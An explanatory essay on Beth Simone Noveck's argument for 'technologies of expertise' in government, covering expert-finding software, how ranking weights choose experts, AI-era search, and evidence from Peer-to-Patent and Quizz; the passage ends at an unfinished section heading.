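# Beth Simone Noveck's "Smart Citizens, Smarter State" and the technologies of expertise

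## What does the book argue?

In *Smart Citizens, Smarter State* (Harvard University Press, 2015), the American law professor Beth Simone Noveck argues that public institutions would solve problems better, and win back some trust, if officials sought out people who know something useful about a problem and asked for their help. She calls the public's useful knowledge "citizen expertise", whether it comes from a degree, a practical skill or lived experience. She calls the tools that record this knowledge, make it searchable and match people to tasks "technologies of expertise". LinkedIn is a familiar example.

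Noveck had tried the idea out before she wrote the book. As a professor at New York Law School, she launched Peer-to-Patent, a website through which volunteers with technical knowledge passed information to US patent examiners. In *Wiki Government* (2009), she used that project to develop a general model for bringing outside knowledge into public agencies. She ran the White House Open Government Initiative under President Obama from 2009 to 2011, and *Smart Citizens, Smarter State* is partly her explanation of why open government fell short.

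### Where open government stalled

On his first day in office, Obama signed a memorandum calling for government to be transparent, participatory and collaborative. According to Freeguard's *Out to Tinder*, Noveck told a London audience that the United States and Britain had both succeeded at transparency but had achieved much less on participation and collaboration.

Noveck's main example is petition sites. The Obama White House opened one, We the People, where anyone could post a demand and gather signatures. She said in London that some of the most popular petitions asked the government to deport the singer Justin Bieber and to build a Death Star. But the lack of useful information in petitions is a bigger problem than silliness. In an interview, Good Authority's *The Obama administration wanted to open up government to citizen input* (2016), Noveck said that petitioners usually give officials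 "a naked demand", without evidence or instructions for meeting it, so officials learn how many people want something but not how to do it.

Noveck grants that petitions draw attention to an issue, which may matter more than she suggests. Zeynep Engin, who reviewed the book, pointed to a British petition against compulsory high heels at work. It passed 100,000 signatures in two days, enough to be considered for debate in Parliament. But this was an easy case for a petition, because the remedy was a ban, which nobody needed special knowledge to think of.

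Crowdsourcing, which means asking a large, undefined group for ideas or work, goes a step further because the people who answer give officials something they can use. It usually takes the form of an open call, which anyone may answer. Noveck welcomes the new people whom open calls bring in, but finds the method too ad hoc and unreliable to build an institution on. In the book, she tries to describe what would be reliable enough.

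### The argument, step by step

The argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Useful knowledge is widely spread, and much of it lies outside government.
2. In the 19th and 20th centuries, governments built institutions in which a professional few make the decisions.
3. They had to, because nobody could gather knowledge from large numbers of distant people. Now anybody can.
4. Software can find out who knows what, and match those people to problems.
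5. Governments should therefore redesign their institutions so that officials ask as a matter of routine.

The book's account of how the institutions arose is historical, while its claims about how widely knowledge is spread and how well software can find it are empirical. The point about communication combines a historical claim about why governments relied on professionals with an empirical one about what has changed. The conclusion is a recommendation that depends on both facts and the value judgement that governments ought to be effective and legitimate and that citizens should do more in them than choose who rules.

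Noveck cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that the knowledge we need never exists in concentrated form. Most of her evidence comes from business and science. The drug company Eli Lilly put research problems to outsiders through a "solver network" called InnoCentive. Netflix paid a million dollars to researchers who improved its film recommendations. Volunteers on a site called Old Weather retyped nineteenth-century ships' logs to build a record of past climate, and in six months did work that would have taken one person 28 years.

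These cases show that outsiders do good work when somebody sets them a clear task. They show less about government, because Netflix could score every entry against its own ratings data, while a ministry choosing between housing policies has no such score. Noveck spends little time on this difference, writing that it "makes intuitive sense" for public institutions to need outside ideas as much as private ones do. Several of her best examples were also open calls, so they support the claim that knowledge is dispersed but not the case for selecting particular people to ask.

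In the Good Authority interview, Noveck said that the limits of communications technology made it necessary to hire the supposed best and brightest into central bureaucracies. Her lecture *Enough of Experts?* (2016) gave other reasons: reformers wanted to put administration on a scientific footing and to reduce corruption and patronage. Easier communication does nothing about patronage, so to argue that governments should now ask everyone, and not only that they can, she has to hold that corruption has become the lesser danger. She does hold this. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's notice of *Smart Citizens, Smarter State* quotes her as worrying less about "corruption and self-interest" than about expertise that goes unused. A reader who thinks capture by interested parties is still the main problem will not accept this step.

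Noveck's first worked example, reoffending among prisoners, fits her argument awkwardly. She reports that college classes in prison significantly reduce reoffending, yet the number of American programmes fell from roughly 350 in 1995 to 12 in 2005. She argues that outsiders could help at several stages, starting with using government data to understand the problem better. But by her own account the studies already existed. The programmes closed largely because Congress had barred prisoners from federal student grants in 1994, which looks more like a lack of political will than a lack of know-how.

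### How governing became a profession

Noveck gives the book's second chapter to the rise of professional government, and she went over the same ground in her 2016 lecture. Before the middle of the 19th century the United States had no formal civil service with examinations and appointment on merit. It had plenty of administration all the same: officials levied taxes, collected duties on ships and paid pensions to veterans. Most of this was local, and merit was not the main qualification for a post. On the frontier, people with no political experience filled the offices because somebody had to. (Nearly all of them were white men, a fact Noveck leaves out of the lecture.)

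Industry and large cities brought problems that this patchwork could not handle, among them labour conditions, railway tariffs and consumer protection. Reformers wanted a stronger, less corrupt state. Universities began to train people in the new political and social sciences, and governments hired them. At the start of the 19th century the federal government employed 780 people, not counting deputy postmasters. It now employs more than two million civilians in the executive branch.

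Noveck also gives an economic explanation for why credentials came to matter so much. In passages that John Kamensky quotes in a summary for the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016), she treats a degree or a professional membership as a proxy for expertise. An official who needs a chemist cannot test every candidate's knowledge of chemistry, and relying on degrees makes the search easier. But when officials forget that the degree is only a proxy and take "professional" and "expert" to mean the same thing, they have no reason to look for expertise elsewhere. They still invite public comments, but only after an agency has drafted and published a rule, and Noveck thinks they do this for legitimacy, with little expectation of learning anything.

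The book persuasively explains why officials stopped looking. It also implies that the proxy was sensible while searching was difficult, so the case for change depends heavily on how much easier searching has become.

### The quarrel with democratic theory

Noveck thinks these institutions rest on a belief that citizens can say what they feel but cannot know enough to help. The book, as quoted by Engin, calls existing practices "deeply distrustful of citizens and their abilities". Noveck had already attributed this belief to Max Weber and Walter Lippmann in *The Single Point of Failure* (2009), an extract from her earlier book. Weber, a German sociologist, trusted detached and objective officials. Lippmann, an American journalist, argued in the 1920s that nobody can master the affairs of a large society, so experts should guide those who run it. In the 2016 lecture, Noveck adds the philosopher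 John Dewey, who she thinks differed from Lippmann only in considering public education equally important. This is hard on Dewey, whom most readers see as Lippmann's democratic opponent.

In 2009 Noveck replied to Weber and Lippmann that professionals are neither as knowledgeable nor as detached as the theory requires. On knowledge, she cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found few signs that expertise made political pundits better forecasters, though this is little evidence about toxicologists or bridge engineers. On detachment, she cites the National Coal Council, whose members almost all represented the coal industry. The Department of Energy had adopted 80 per cent of its recommendations. This example supports her point but also counts against relying on outsiders, because the interested parties were outsiders whom the department had invited to advise.

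Noveck also criticises other supporters of public participation. Advocates of direct democracy want citizens to vote more often on more questions, but she objects that pressing a button does not help anyone work out a complex decision. Deliberative democrats, who follow the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, want citizens of differing views to reason together. She finds this timid because it assumes that ordinary people can do little more than talk. Her example is Listening to the City, a 2002 event at which 4,500 New Yorkers met in person, and 800 more online, to discuss the first designs for the World Trade Center site. The participants disliked the designs and officials dropped them, but nobody then asked the participants to help with the new plans or the clean-up. Noveck concludes that deliberation is "toothless", which seems too strong, given that the meeting made the architects start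 again. Her narrower complaint, that the organisers collected opinions from thousands of people and used none of their skills, is fair.

Noveck proposed collaboration in place of deliberation. Officials break a problem into parts, and people take the parts they know about. In 2009 she trusted people to find those parts for themselves, and she based her claim that collaboration is egalitarian on this freedom to choose. By 2015 she doubted that the right people would hear of the opportunity. The main addition in "Smart Citizens, Smarter State" is therefore targeting, which means sending a request to people chosen for what they know.

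### What would be different

Targeting would supplement methods such as votes and petitions. In a vote, citizens answer a question that somebody else has framed. When the Greek government asked its citizens in July 2015 to say yes or no to their creditors' terms, an accountant with a good idea about tax collection could not suggest it on the ballot. A petition, such as those on We the People, lets citizens frame the demand themselves but still records only what they want.

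Stakeholder committees meet a few times a year to collect advice and write a report. In London, Noveck gave the example of an eleven-person panel advising on higher education funding. According to Engin, the book criticises such committees because their members sit as representatives of interests, which makes what they know secondary. For a 2016 project on the Zika virus, Noveck's research centre, the GovLab, invited the World Health Organization, as any committee would have done, but also an engineer who builds drones that spot rubbish, where mosquitoes breed.

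Open crowdsourcing comes closest to her proposal. On Challenge.gov, US agencies offer prizes for solutions to hard problems, and by late 2016 they had run more than seven hundred contests. Noveck admires the site but complains that few people know about it. With targeting, officials would seek out particular people to ask. In *How can data-rich technology drive better citizen engagement* (2016), Noveck gives the example of a city planning bicycle lanes, which would write to transport engineers, urban planners, cyclists and cab drivers. She calls this crowdsourcing "wisely" rather than "widely". She would also keep the open call because, as she conceded in London, officials who choose whom to ask may end up with the same people they usually consult.

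### A Brain Trust for the 21st century

In the book's seventh chapter, Noveck proposes a successor to the Brain Trust, the advisers who helped Franklin Roosevelt work out a response to the Great Depression. Boston Review's notice of *Smart Citizens, Smarter State* describes the proposal as a hybrid of the searchable staff directory and the public website where people compete or answer questions. Examples of the first include the Profiles software that the US Food and Drug Administration uses to find reviewers for medical devices. Examples of the second include Kaggle for data science and Stack Exchange for programming. Officials would use the combined platform to "push out requests, questions, challenges and invitations" to whoever might be able to help.

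Some of those people already work for the government. GovInsider's *Obama's Open Gov Guru* describes a small example, New York's Volunteer Language Bank, where city staff register the languages they speak and colleagues call on them when a professional translator is too expensive or unavailable. Others are credentialed experts outside government, such as the academics found through Profiles. The rest have know-how but no credentials. Noveck wrote in 2009 that someone may be an expert on wetlands because she has a professional qualification or because she lives beside one.

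In the passages Kamensky quotes, Noveck argues that major problems do not stay solved in a complex and changing world, so a one-time report is the wrong product. She wants consultation to become part of an office's daily work, with officials trying things and then consulting again.

Officials would still have plenty to do. Recognising citizen expertise "does not mean jettisoning the professionals", Noveck writes in a passage that Engin quotes, and new public servants will need better training than the old ones. They decide what to ask and whom, keep the conversation going and turn the answers into something an agency can act on. Noveck says that officials should "decide with citizens rather than for them", a phrase that is vague about who makes the final decision. In Peer-to-Patent, the examiner made the decision using information from volunteers, and most of her examples work the same way.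 Officials also keep a good deal of power over the answer because they frame the question.

Noveck's proposals leave elections as they are. When someone in London objected that her vision lacked political will, she replied that her work starts the day after an election.

### Expertise as citizenship

The eighth chapter, "Smarter Citizenship", argues that contributing expertise is a way of being a citizen, on a par with voting. Noveck's favourite example is PulsePoint, an app that began in the fire department of San Ramon, California. It monitors emergency calls and alerts registered users trained in CPR when someone nearby needs it. Noveck wrote that by early 2016, 1,400 American communities used the app and it had helped more than 7,000 victims. In her view, a person who responds to an alert takes part in governing, "even if only in a small way", whether or not they can name a single member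 of Congress.

Noveck's claim that contributing expertise is a form of civic engagement is separate from her claim that expertise improves decisions, though she usually makes the two together. Boston Review divides them by audience, with effectiveness for officials and civic engagement for democratic theorists. Either claim could be true without the other. If agencies asked the right people and their decisions came out no better, the claim about effectiveness would fail, but the people who answered would still have taken part in public work. Conversely, a highly paid consultant may greatly improve a decision without performing an act of citizenship.

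The claims also call for different numbers of people. Noveck said in 2009 that to make a good decision on an obscure regulation, an agency may want only the five or ten or hundred people who understand it. That is far too few for citizenship, which belongs to everyone and so cannot depend on having such expertise. Noveck conceded that Peer-to-Patent alone is no model of equality, since it demands highly technical knowledge. Her answer was that a thousand projects on a thousand subjects would give doctors and teachers their turn as well as patent experts.

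## How do technologies of expertise find the right people?

A thousand projects would mean a thousand searches for people who know something useful, and Noveck illustrates the difficulty with a search that failed. In the early 2000s, American helicopters in Afghanistan threw up dust that blinded their pilots, a hazard the military calls a "brownout", and people died. The manager whose job was to solve the problem did not know where to turn. Noveck, in *Bridging the Knowledge Gap*, reports that the man sitting almost opposite him had flown the same Black Hawk helicopters for nine years. Civil service titles such as "assistant director" gave no hint of this. (The story comes from an Air Force scientist, and Noveck does not say whether the man would have known how to fix the problem.)

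In autumn 2008 the Air Force Research Laboratory launched Aristotle, a searchable directory of who knew what and who had done what. Noveck calls such directories "expert networks". Her other main example is Profiles, the Harvard software that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted.

### Building a profile

Aristotle's engineers took data on people's skills from existing records instead of asking everyone to fill in a form, which people tend not to do. GovLab's *Department of Defense* (2016) describes links to personnel systems, the department's archive of technical information, its address list and the web. Users who logged in with an official identity card already had a profile, and could correct it, delete parts of it or add job history, languages and certificates. The pilot eventually had 12,000 users.

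Profiles starts from an employer's staff records and searches PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for each person's publications. Researchers who share a name are hard to tell apart. According to Harvard Catalyst's *Profiles Research Networking Software*, the program distinguishes them by comparing name variants, email addresses, institutions, co-authors, journals and subjects, and uses researchers' corrections to improve its next search. According to GovLab's *FDA*, the FDA's version added people's past project roles and their own accounts of their skills.

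The software then reduces each person's papers to a list of weighted keywords. The weights depend on the person's place in the list of authors, how central the topic is to the paper, the paper's date and citations, and how common the keyword is in the literature. This method treats authorship as evidence of knowledge, which is usually reasonable, but it may miss a technician who kept the equipment running for ten years without being named as an author.

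Profiles also automatically connects people who have written papers together, belong to the same part of an organisation or work near each other, and it suggests "similar people" who share keywords. Users can add mentors and other contacts that no database records. Co-authorship links tend to lead officials from one expert to people that expert already knows, while keyword suggestions are more likely to turn up someone the expert doesn't know.

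### From a problem to a list of names

In Noveck's example, an FDA official searches for "stent", a small tube that holds an artery open, and Profiles lists the relevant staff with reasons for suggesting each one. This search is easy because everyone uses the same word for the device. GovLab's *Health and Human Services* (2016) identifies translating a device into searchable skills as the pilot's central challenge. Noveck notes that new devices often go by different names in different fields, and that the most useful person may work in a field nobody thought of. She suggests that an entomologist who studies anthills might know the most about green building, but few officials with a question about buildings would think to search for "ants".

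Once the official has chosen the terms, the software has to rank people. *Comparing Retrieval Methods for Academic Advisor Discovery* (2026) describes two standard methods. One pools every document associated with a person into a single text and estimates how probable the words of the query would be in a text like that. The other looks for relevant documents first and then credits the people connected with them, roughly as follows:

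person's score = sum over documents of (relevance to the query × strength of the person's connection)

If a report has a relevance of 0.8 and a person's connection to it is 0.5, the report adds 0.4 to that person's score. Pooling suits people who have written about one subject throughout their careers, while the document method can pick out a single relevant report by someone whose career has been more varied. Both methods miss knowledge that nobody wrote down.

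Aristotle and Profiles both let users click "Why?" to see the reasons for a result. According to Harvard Medical School, a search for "asthma" on Harvard's own site returns nearly 1,000 researchers, each with a link to the papers that produced the match. An official can therefore check that a result is based on relevant work, but these explanations don't help the official notice who is missing from the results.

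The best-qualified person may still be the wrong one to ask. GoodSAM, a British service like PulsePoint, alerts off-duty doctors, nurses and police officers to emergencies near them. A person in cardiac arrest needs a trained helper within a few hundred metres, so the country's leading cardiologist can't help from another city. With Profiles, GovLab similarly worried that good academics might be too busy to help, or might write at a length that regulators could not use. Publications and staff records contain little about a person's willingness to help. An answer on a public website is better evidence, because the person who wrote it has already helped a stranger.

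Officials may also use a directory without looking for new people. The World Bank built one called SkillFinder to help staff find peer reviewers. According to an extract from Noveck's book published by Brecknell (2016), staff mostly used it in its first year to look up people they already knew in their own departments, to plan reorganisations.

### What each signal misses

Before Profiles, the FDA relied on credentials. It drew up a list of outside experts from two dozen membership bodies, including the Society of Thoracic Surgeons. As Noveck points out, membership in the society shows little more than that someone practises thoracic surgery. A doctoral student writing a dissertation on the device under review would not be on the list.

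Publications are more specific, and searching them would find the student once a paper came out. Such a search favours people whose jobs reward writing, and job history helps to find the others. A good personnel record would have identified the helicopter pilot, who may never have published anything about dust. But job titles are vague, an employer holds records only for its own people, and nine years in a post do not prove that someone was good at it.

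Aristotle combined these signals but might still have missed the pilot. The DTIC, the Pentagon's technical information centre, described Aristotle as a tool for the science and technology community. The Defense Department later planned to extend it to more than 200,000 people. Even then, the pilot would have appeared only if a linked database recorded his flying or he had entered it himself.

Peer ratings come closer to measuring what people can do. On Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange family, users earn a reputation score from votes on their answers. IEEE Computer Society's *A Question (and an Answer) about Expertise in the Stack Overflow Universe* (2023) reports that five Canadian researchers examined more than 93,000 users with high scores and concluded that reputation is not always a good guide to expertise. One plausible reason is that a clear answer to a common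 beginner's question can collect more votes than a brilliant answer to a rare question. *Gaming Expertise Metrics*, which drew on 14 interviews with users, found that old disputes about who counts as an expert also carry over into such scores. Officials can still read a user's answers, whereas a diploma gives them no work to examine.

Kaggle's data science contests are stricter still. The site scores each entry against answers it withholds from contestants, so their charm and job titles don't affect the result. But somebody has to define the task first, and a high rank doesn't show that the winner could have spotted the problem or would understand how, for example, a hospital works.

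The remaining method is self-description, which covers skills that no institution would think to record. The Living Library reproduces Noveck's account of a New York police database that the department can use to find an officer able to deal with a runaway beehive. But self-description depends on people being honest, confident and willing to fill in their details. According to a GovLab reading list, a 2013 study by Alessandro Bozzon and colleagues tried to find experts through social networks, and found that what people wrote about themselves was generally less useful than what they had created or shared. LinkedIn did worse than the other networks in every subject, which is awkward for Noveck because she treats it as a model. Her own GovLab tried to improve on the usual profile with Network of Innovators, an app where people say whether they can do a thing, explain it, or only point to someone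 who can.

### How the weights choose the expert

Every signal misses somebody, so a designer will want to combine several and must then decide how much each one counts. Suppose an agency wants advice on a stent that keeps jamming during insertion, and its software has scored two people from 0 to 1.

| | Publications | Job history | Self-description | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
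| Technician | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.57 |

If the agency ranks by publications alone, the researcher wins by 0.9 to 0. If it weights the three signals equally, the technician wins by 0.57 to 0.47. If it splits the weight not given to publications evenly between the other two signals, the researcher comes first whenever publications count for more than 40 per cent. The choice of weights therefore decides which of them counts as the expert, even though what they know hasn't changed.

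The technician's zero is also questionable, because it reflects a lack of papers, which technicians aren't expected to write. If the software treated that score as missing and averaged the other two, the technician would have 0.85 and win easily.

A designer could justify a set of weights by showing that the people it selects give better advice, but in 2016 there was little such evidence. On her book's website, Noveck admits that the field does not understand which kinds of expertise are most helpful to identify. Aristotle could have provided some answers, but its managers only counted users before the Defense Department shelved it in 2013 to save money.

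### What AI has changed

In 2023 the FDA was still trying to assemble a complete directory. Hope and Norris, in *Sharing Data Through the FDA Expertise and Research Portal*, told an agency symposium that staff profiles were kept in several places and were often incomplete or out of date. Their portal runs on a commercial product that uses AI to collect publications and other research, with permanent identifiers for authors and papers to keep the records accurate. FDA staff could use it to find colleagues to consult on a review. Like Aristotle's database links fifteen years earlier, the AI spares people from typing in their own achievements. The search still works by keyword and filter, so an official with a device that has an unusual name is not much better off.

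Language models help more with that problem. They can turn a passage into a list of numbers, called an "embedding", so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for "stent" can then find somebody who writes about "vascular scaffolds". *Comparing Retrieval Methods* applies the idea to 768 computer science professors at nine American universities, merging each professor's research areas, biography and sometimes abstracts into one text. This is the old pooling method, but it matches synonyms better. The test used only five queries, though, because the researchers had no standard benchmark for finding academic advisers and had to make their own.

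Language models can also rewrite the query and reorder the results. TalentCLEF is a research competition in matching people with jobs. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (2026) reports that several teams had a language model re-rank the first list of candidates, and that one team used a model to expand the query with related text. Query expansion automates some of the translation that proved so hard in the FDA pilot.

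LinkedIn does something similar in its job search. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes a small model that scores how well each job matches a user's request. A written company policy defines how to grade relevance. The policy serves the same purpose as the weights in the stent example, but an outsider would find it much harder to work out why one result ranked above another.

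AI agents may soon let officials find experts without a directory. *xbench* (2025) tests such agents on 50 real cases from headhunters, 30 per cent of which ask the agent to find people who meet a set of conditions. The graders check for invented results, a risk that Aristotle's users did not face. Because these agents search public information, they could find a professor anywhere in the world but miss a pilot whose flying hours are in a personnel file.

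They may also bring back the bias towards credentials that Noveck wanted to escape. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) gave eight language models the same papers and changed only the signs of prestige. This altered 39.2 per cent of recommendations, generally in favour of the more prestigious option, and the journal or conference mattered more than the author's institution. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found that models favour recent, collaborative and incremental work but show no other notable bias compared with real-world patterns. The two results are compatible, since a model could reproduce the existing distribution of attention and still favour a paper because it appeared in a famous journal. Both studies concern papers, but if searches for people show the same bias, they will have to give job history a good deal of weight to find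 the technician.

The 2015 book anticipated a use for AI in government, because language models now do parts of the work of matching people to questions better than keywords did. Noveck did not predict language models, and her scheme assumed that software would find a person who could answer the question, with no role for software that answers it directly.

### From choosing people to sorting answers

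Noveck returned to the subject in *Reboot: AI and the Race to Save Democracy* (Yale University Press, June 2026). She still wants officials to draw on outside knowledge routinely, but she now sees a different obstacle. In her summary of the book, *Why the Future of Democracy May Depend on AI*, she recalls that more than 125,000 people submitted 44,000 policy ideas during the 2008 presidential transition, and the team could not find the good ones. In the podcast *How technology can help save democracy*, West and Noveck (2026) discuss the 22 million comments that the US communications regulator later received on its net neutrality rules. Noveck concludes there that governments so rarely ask for outside knowledge because they lack the ability to listen.

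In 2015 Noveck proposed to fix the weakness of open calls by choosing whom to ask, but she is now more willing to ask everybody and have AI sort the replies. Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents for ideas about the city's future, and nearly 8,000 people offered almost 4,000. AI tools grouped the ideas and showed where people agreed, and the results are shaping a 25-year plan. In Route Fifty's *Former New Jersey official argues AI could strengthen, not weaken, democratic institutions* (2026), Noveck said that Bogotá had heard from 50,000 people in two weeks about how to spend part of its budget.

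Matching survives in *Reboot*, but the software often matches something other than people and tasks. Staff at Brazil's Senate use AI to match the public's questions to the topics of hearings, and to notice when a new bill resembles an idea that a resident has already submitted. In Los Angeles, a system analyses hundreds of factors to predict who is likely to become homeless, and caseworkers telephone those people to offer help. This is targeting too, but the city chooses people for what they need, and the knowledge is the city's knowledge of them. (Noveck says that she is not sure how Los Angeles measures its success.)

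Sorting replies has a weakness that selecting experts did not. A tool that looks for agreement among thousands of answers picks out the common ones, but often only one person gives the expert answer. If the Air Force had asked everyone in the Pentagon about brownouts and read a summary of the common themes, the pilot's answer might have been lost. Officials could set the software to look for unusual and well-supported answers, but it would then need a way to assess who knows the subject, which would again require the signals and weights used in 2015.

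Noveck's examples have also shifted from asking people what they know to asking what they want. In her earlier slides, *Swipe Right to Fix the World*, she urged governments to ask people what they know and can do, not just what they feel. But Bowling Green asked residents what they wanted for their city, and New Jersey's chief forester did the same for the future of the state's parks, using AI to work through the feedback. These are good questions, but they are closer to the opinion-gathering she used to criticise.

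### What can citizens still supply?

The drift makes more sense if machines can now supply much of the technical knowledge. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) describes a version of the expert-finding problem in which researchers rank a large collection of language models, rather than people, by how well each is likely to answer a given question. An official who wants to know what materials stents contain can ask a model right away, whereas convening a qualified review panel at the FDA used to take up to nine months.

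Models compete most directly with published expertise, since they are trained largely on published text. Citizens have a clearer advantage where the knowledge is local, recent or unrecorded. Noveck's best example in *Reboot* is a tool that explains special education plans to the parents of disabled children. These plans can run to 50 pages of legal and technical language. A model can translate and summarise a plan, but the parents who helped design the tool knew which passages had baffled them and what they needed to be able to say to a school.

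People also have to take responsibility for answers. New Jersey runs a service that answers business owners' questions at any hour, but only with replies that a human has checked. If a question is new, a member of staff checks the answer, emails it the next day and adds it to the database. The experts here are officials, but the same design would also let a state ask an experienced restaurant owner to check the advice on opening a restaurant. People are also needed for physical help that text can't replace, such as CPR from a trained bystander.

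This is a problem for a system like Profiles, which is best at finding people through their publications, because models now supply published knowledge more easily than other kinds. The experience of a parent or a pilot is harder to replace and leaves far fewer records for software to search. To find this experience, officials may have to keep the open call, which lets people volunteer.

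## Does asking the right people work better than asking everyone?

Noveck expects targeting to bring better or faster help than the open call. Researchers can test this claim, and how much officials lose by relying on the open call depends on whether it is true. On the book's website, Noveck is more cautious and treats it as something still to be found out. She lists three unanswered questions there: which kinds of expertise to look for, how expertise affects people's willingness to collaborate, and whether finding experts makes institutions better at solving problems.

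A direct test would be easy to design. An agency would put the same question to the public and to a selected group, have judges score the replies without knowing who sent them, and then follow what happened to the decision. Each existing study does part of this.

### Peer-to-Patent

An inventor can patent only something new, so a patent examiner has to search for "prior art", which means earlier patents, articles or products that already contain the idea. Examiners have between 8 and 25 hours for a whole application. In software, much of the prior art is outside the patent records they know best.

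From June 2007 to June 2009, Peer-to-Patent let volunteers help with the search. If an inventor agreed, the organisers posted the application online. Volunteers discussed it, submitted documents with notes on their relevance, and rated each other's finds. The site sent up to ten of the best documents to the examiner, who decided how to use them. Inventors had good reason to agree, because the patent office moved their applications up the queue at no charge.

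The scheme mixed an open call with targeting. Anyone could register, but students at New York Law School also summarised each application, looked for specialists in its field and wrote to them at universities and companies.

According to USPTO's *A New Pilot Program Concerning Public Submission of Peer Reviewed Prior Art* (2011), a notice from the US Patent and Trademark Office, more than 2,700 people registered and more than 500 of them reviewed an application. They submitted 603 documents on 189 applications. In 30 cases, the examiner's first decision used a volunteer's document to reject at least one of the inventor's claims. In half of those cases the examiner had found the same document independently. That leaves 15 applications, or 8 per cent, in which volunteers supplied useful evidence that the examiner had missed. (Some applications were slow to reach an examiner. USPTO's *Peer Reviewed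 Prior Art Pilot @ Glance* (2009) counts 104 decisions by that October, 22 of which relied on volunteers' documents.)

Harvey, a director at the patent office, reports in *Pilot Concerning Public Submission of Peer Reviewed Prior Art* that of 26 examiners surveyed, 59 per cent found the documents helpful and 92 per cent would have welcomed another such application. But Harvey also asked whether the process was practical for the 400,000 or more applications that arrive every year. At the pilot's ratio of reviewers to applications, reviewing them all would take over a million volunteers.

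The patent office's figures do not show what would have happened without the volunteers. In *The Unintended Consequences of Crowd-sourced Patent Examination*, Mitra-Kahn and Kim tried to find out by comparing 221 applications from the pilot with 567 ordinary ones in the same technical fields. They followed each application until the office allowed it or the inventor gave up. The simple averages hardly differ, with the office allowing 66 per cent of the pilot applications and 62 per cent of the others.

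Inventors chose whether to join, however, so the two groups may have differed from the start. To correct for this, Mitra-Kahn and Kim used the delay between an application's filing and its publication, which was often caused by missing paperwork. Inventors who had lost time had more reason to want the fast track, and Mitra-Kahn and Kim assume that the delay didn't affect the outcome in any other way. By this estimate, joining the pilot led inventors to file about 1.5 more requests to continue after a "final" rejection, and examiners to write about 2.4 more search reports. Joining also made a patent less likely, though this result was only marginally significant. Within the pilot group, extra documents from volunteers had no significant effect on whether the office allowed the patent. Mitra-Kahn and Kim conclude that the office was wise to stop the pilot.

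The finding that the pilot made more work for examiners is uncertain because it depends entirely on the assumption about delay. Before the correction, pilot applications had slightly fewer search reports than ordinary ones, at 1.93 against 2.04. The assumption fails if inventors who forget to send drawings also write weaker claims, as they may. The finding that extra documents changed nothing rests on only 221 applications, so a modest effect could easily have been missed. Still, the study does not support the hope that volunteers would save examiners time.

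None of this evidence compares targeting with an open call. Mitra-Kahn and Kim compared outside help with no outside help, and nobody seems to have checked whether the specialists the students recruited did better than people who simply turned up.

The patent office ran a second pilot from October 2010 to September 2011. USPTO's *Peer Review Pilot FY2011* describes a wider range of subjects, including biotechnology and telecommunications, and up to 1,000 applications, with at most six documents for each. The office then dropped the scheme. According to GovLab's *Peer to Patent*, the scheme led to looser rules on outsiders' objections to pending applications, which Congress wrote into law in 2011, and inspired pilots in Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Mitra-Kahn and Kim note that the British, Australian and Japanese pilots attracted few inventors and few experts. Peer-to-Patent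 also led to Ask Patents, a public question site run by Stack Exchange. The open call was therefore most of what lasted from Peer-to-Patent.

### Quizz

GovLab cites more encouraging figures from Quizz, an experiment that used online advertisements to recruit people for short quizzes, but the original paper doesn't support either figure as GovLab states it. GovLab says that advertising a health quiz to people browsing WebMD or the Mayo Clinic's site raised participation tenfold, and that those people were 20 per cent more likely to answer correctly than people who came from elsewhere.

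In the system that Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich describe in *Quizz* (2014), people who clicked on an advertisement got multiple-choice questions. The software used questions with known answers to estimate how much each person knew, and used competent people's replies to answer the others. It also sent Google's advertising system a measure of how much each visitor had contributed, so that Google could show the advertisements to more people like the good contributors.

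To isolate the effect of targeting, the researchers ran two campaigns for the same quiz, with the same budget and advertisements. The targeted campaign used keywords on the quiz's subject and sent feedback to Google. The other used keywords from all of the project's roughly eight quizzes and sent no feedback. Both attracted about the same number of visitors.

| | Targeted | Less targeted | Ratio |
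|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors who took part | 34.62% | 13.43% | 2.6 |
| Answers | 2,866 | 279 | 10.3 |
| Total information (bits) | 7,560 | 610 | 12.4 |
| Information per answer (bits) | 2.64 | 2.19 | 1.2 |

The tenfold increase was in answers. The share of visitors who took part rose by a factor of 2.6, and those who did take part answered more questions each. (A caption in the paper describes a ninefold difference in participants, which may be how the mistake arose.)

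The paper does not give the percentage of correct answers for each campaign. GovLab's 20 per cent probably comes from the last row, where the targeted group supplied 21 per cent more information per answer. For a question with *n* options and a person who is right with probability *q*, Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich define this as:

information = log₂ *n* + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂ [(1 − *q*) / (*n* − 1)]

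Somebody who guesses at random supplies no information, and somebody who is always right supplies the maximum, log₂ *n* bits for a question with *n* options. In between, information grows faster than accuracy. With four options, a person who is right 80 per cent of the time supplies 0.96 bits per answer, and one who is right 85 per cent of the time supplies 1.15 bits, which is 20 per cent more.

Even with the figures corrected, Quizz is good evidence that targeting brings in more help for the same money. It also fits Noveck's argument about credentials. The researchers had doubted that ordinary internet users knew enough medicine to be useful, but Google found some who did on health sites, whose readers were mostly interested members of the public, not doctors. Targeting did less well for a quiz matching artists to songs, because the system could not find a group who knew songs across so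 many kinds of music. A reliable answer cost 54 cents in that quiz, compared with 2 cents in the one on disease symptoms.

However, the less targeted campaign also chose its audience by keyword, so it was not an open call. The two campaigns differed in both keywords and feedback, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of keywords from those of feedback. Much of Quizz's quality came about because unpaid visitors who kept getting answers wrong tended to stop, while workers the researchers hired for comparison carried on at barely better than chance. GovLab itself concludes that "self-selection is more important than selection", which is a point in favour of letting people volunteer.

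Governments would find it hard to copy Quizz's method for their more difficult questions. Quizz could measure competence because some of its questions had known answers. An agency could test volunteers on settled facts about prisons before asking them how to reduce reoffending, but someone who knows the facts may still have no good ideas.

### Economists on Wikipedia

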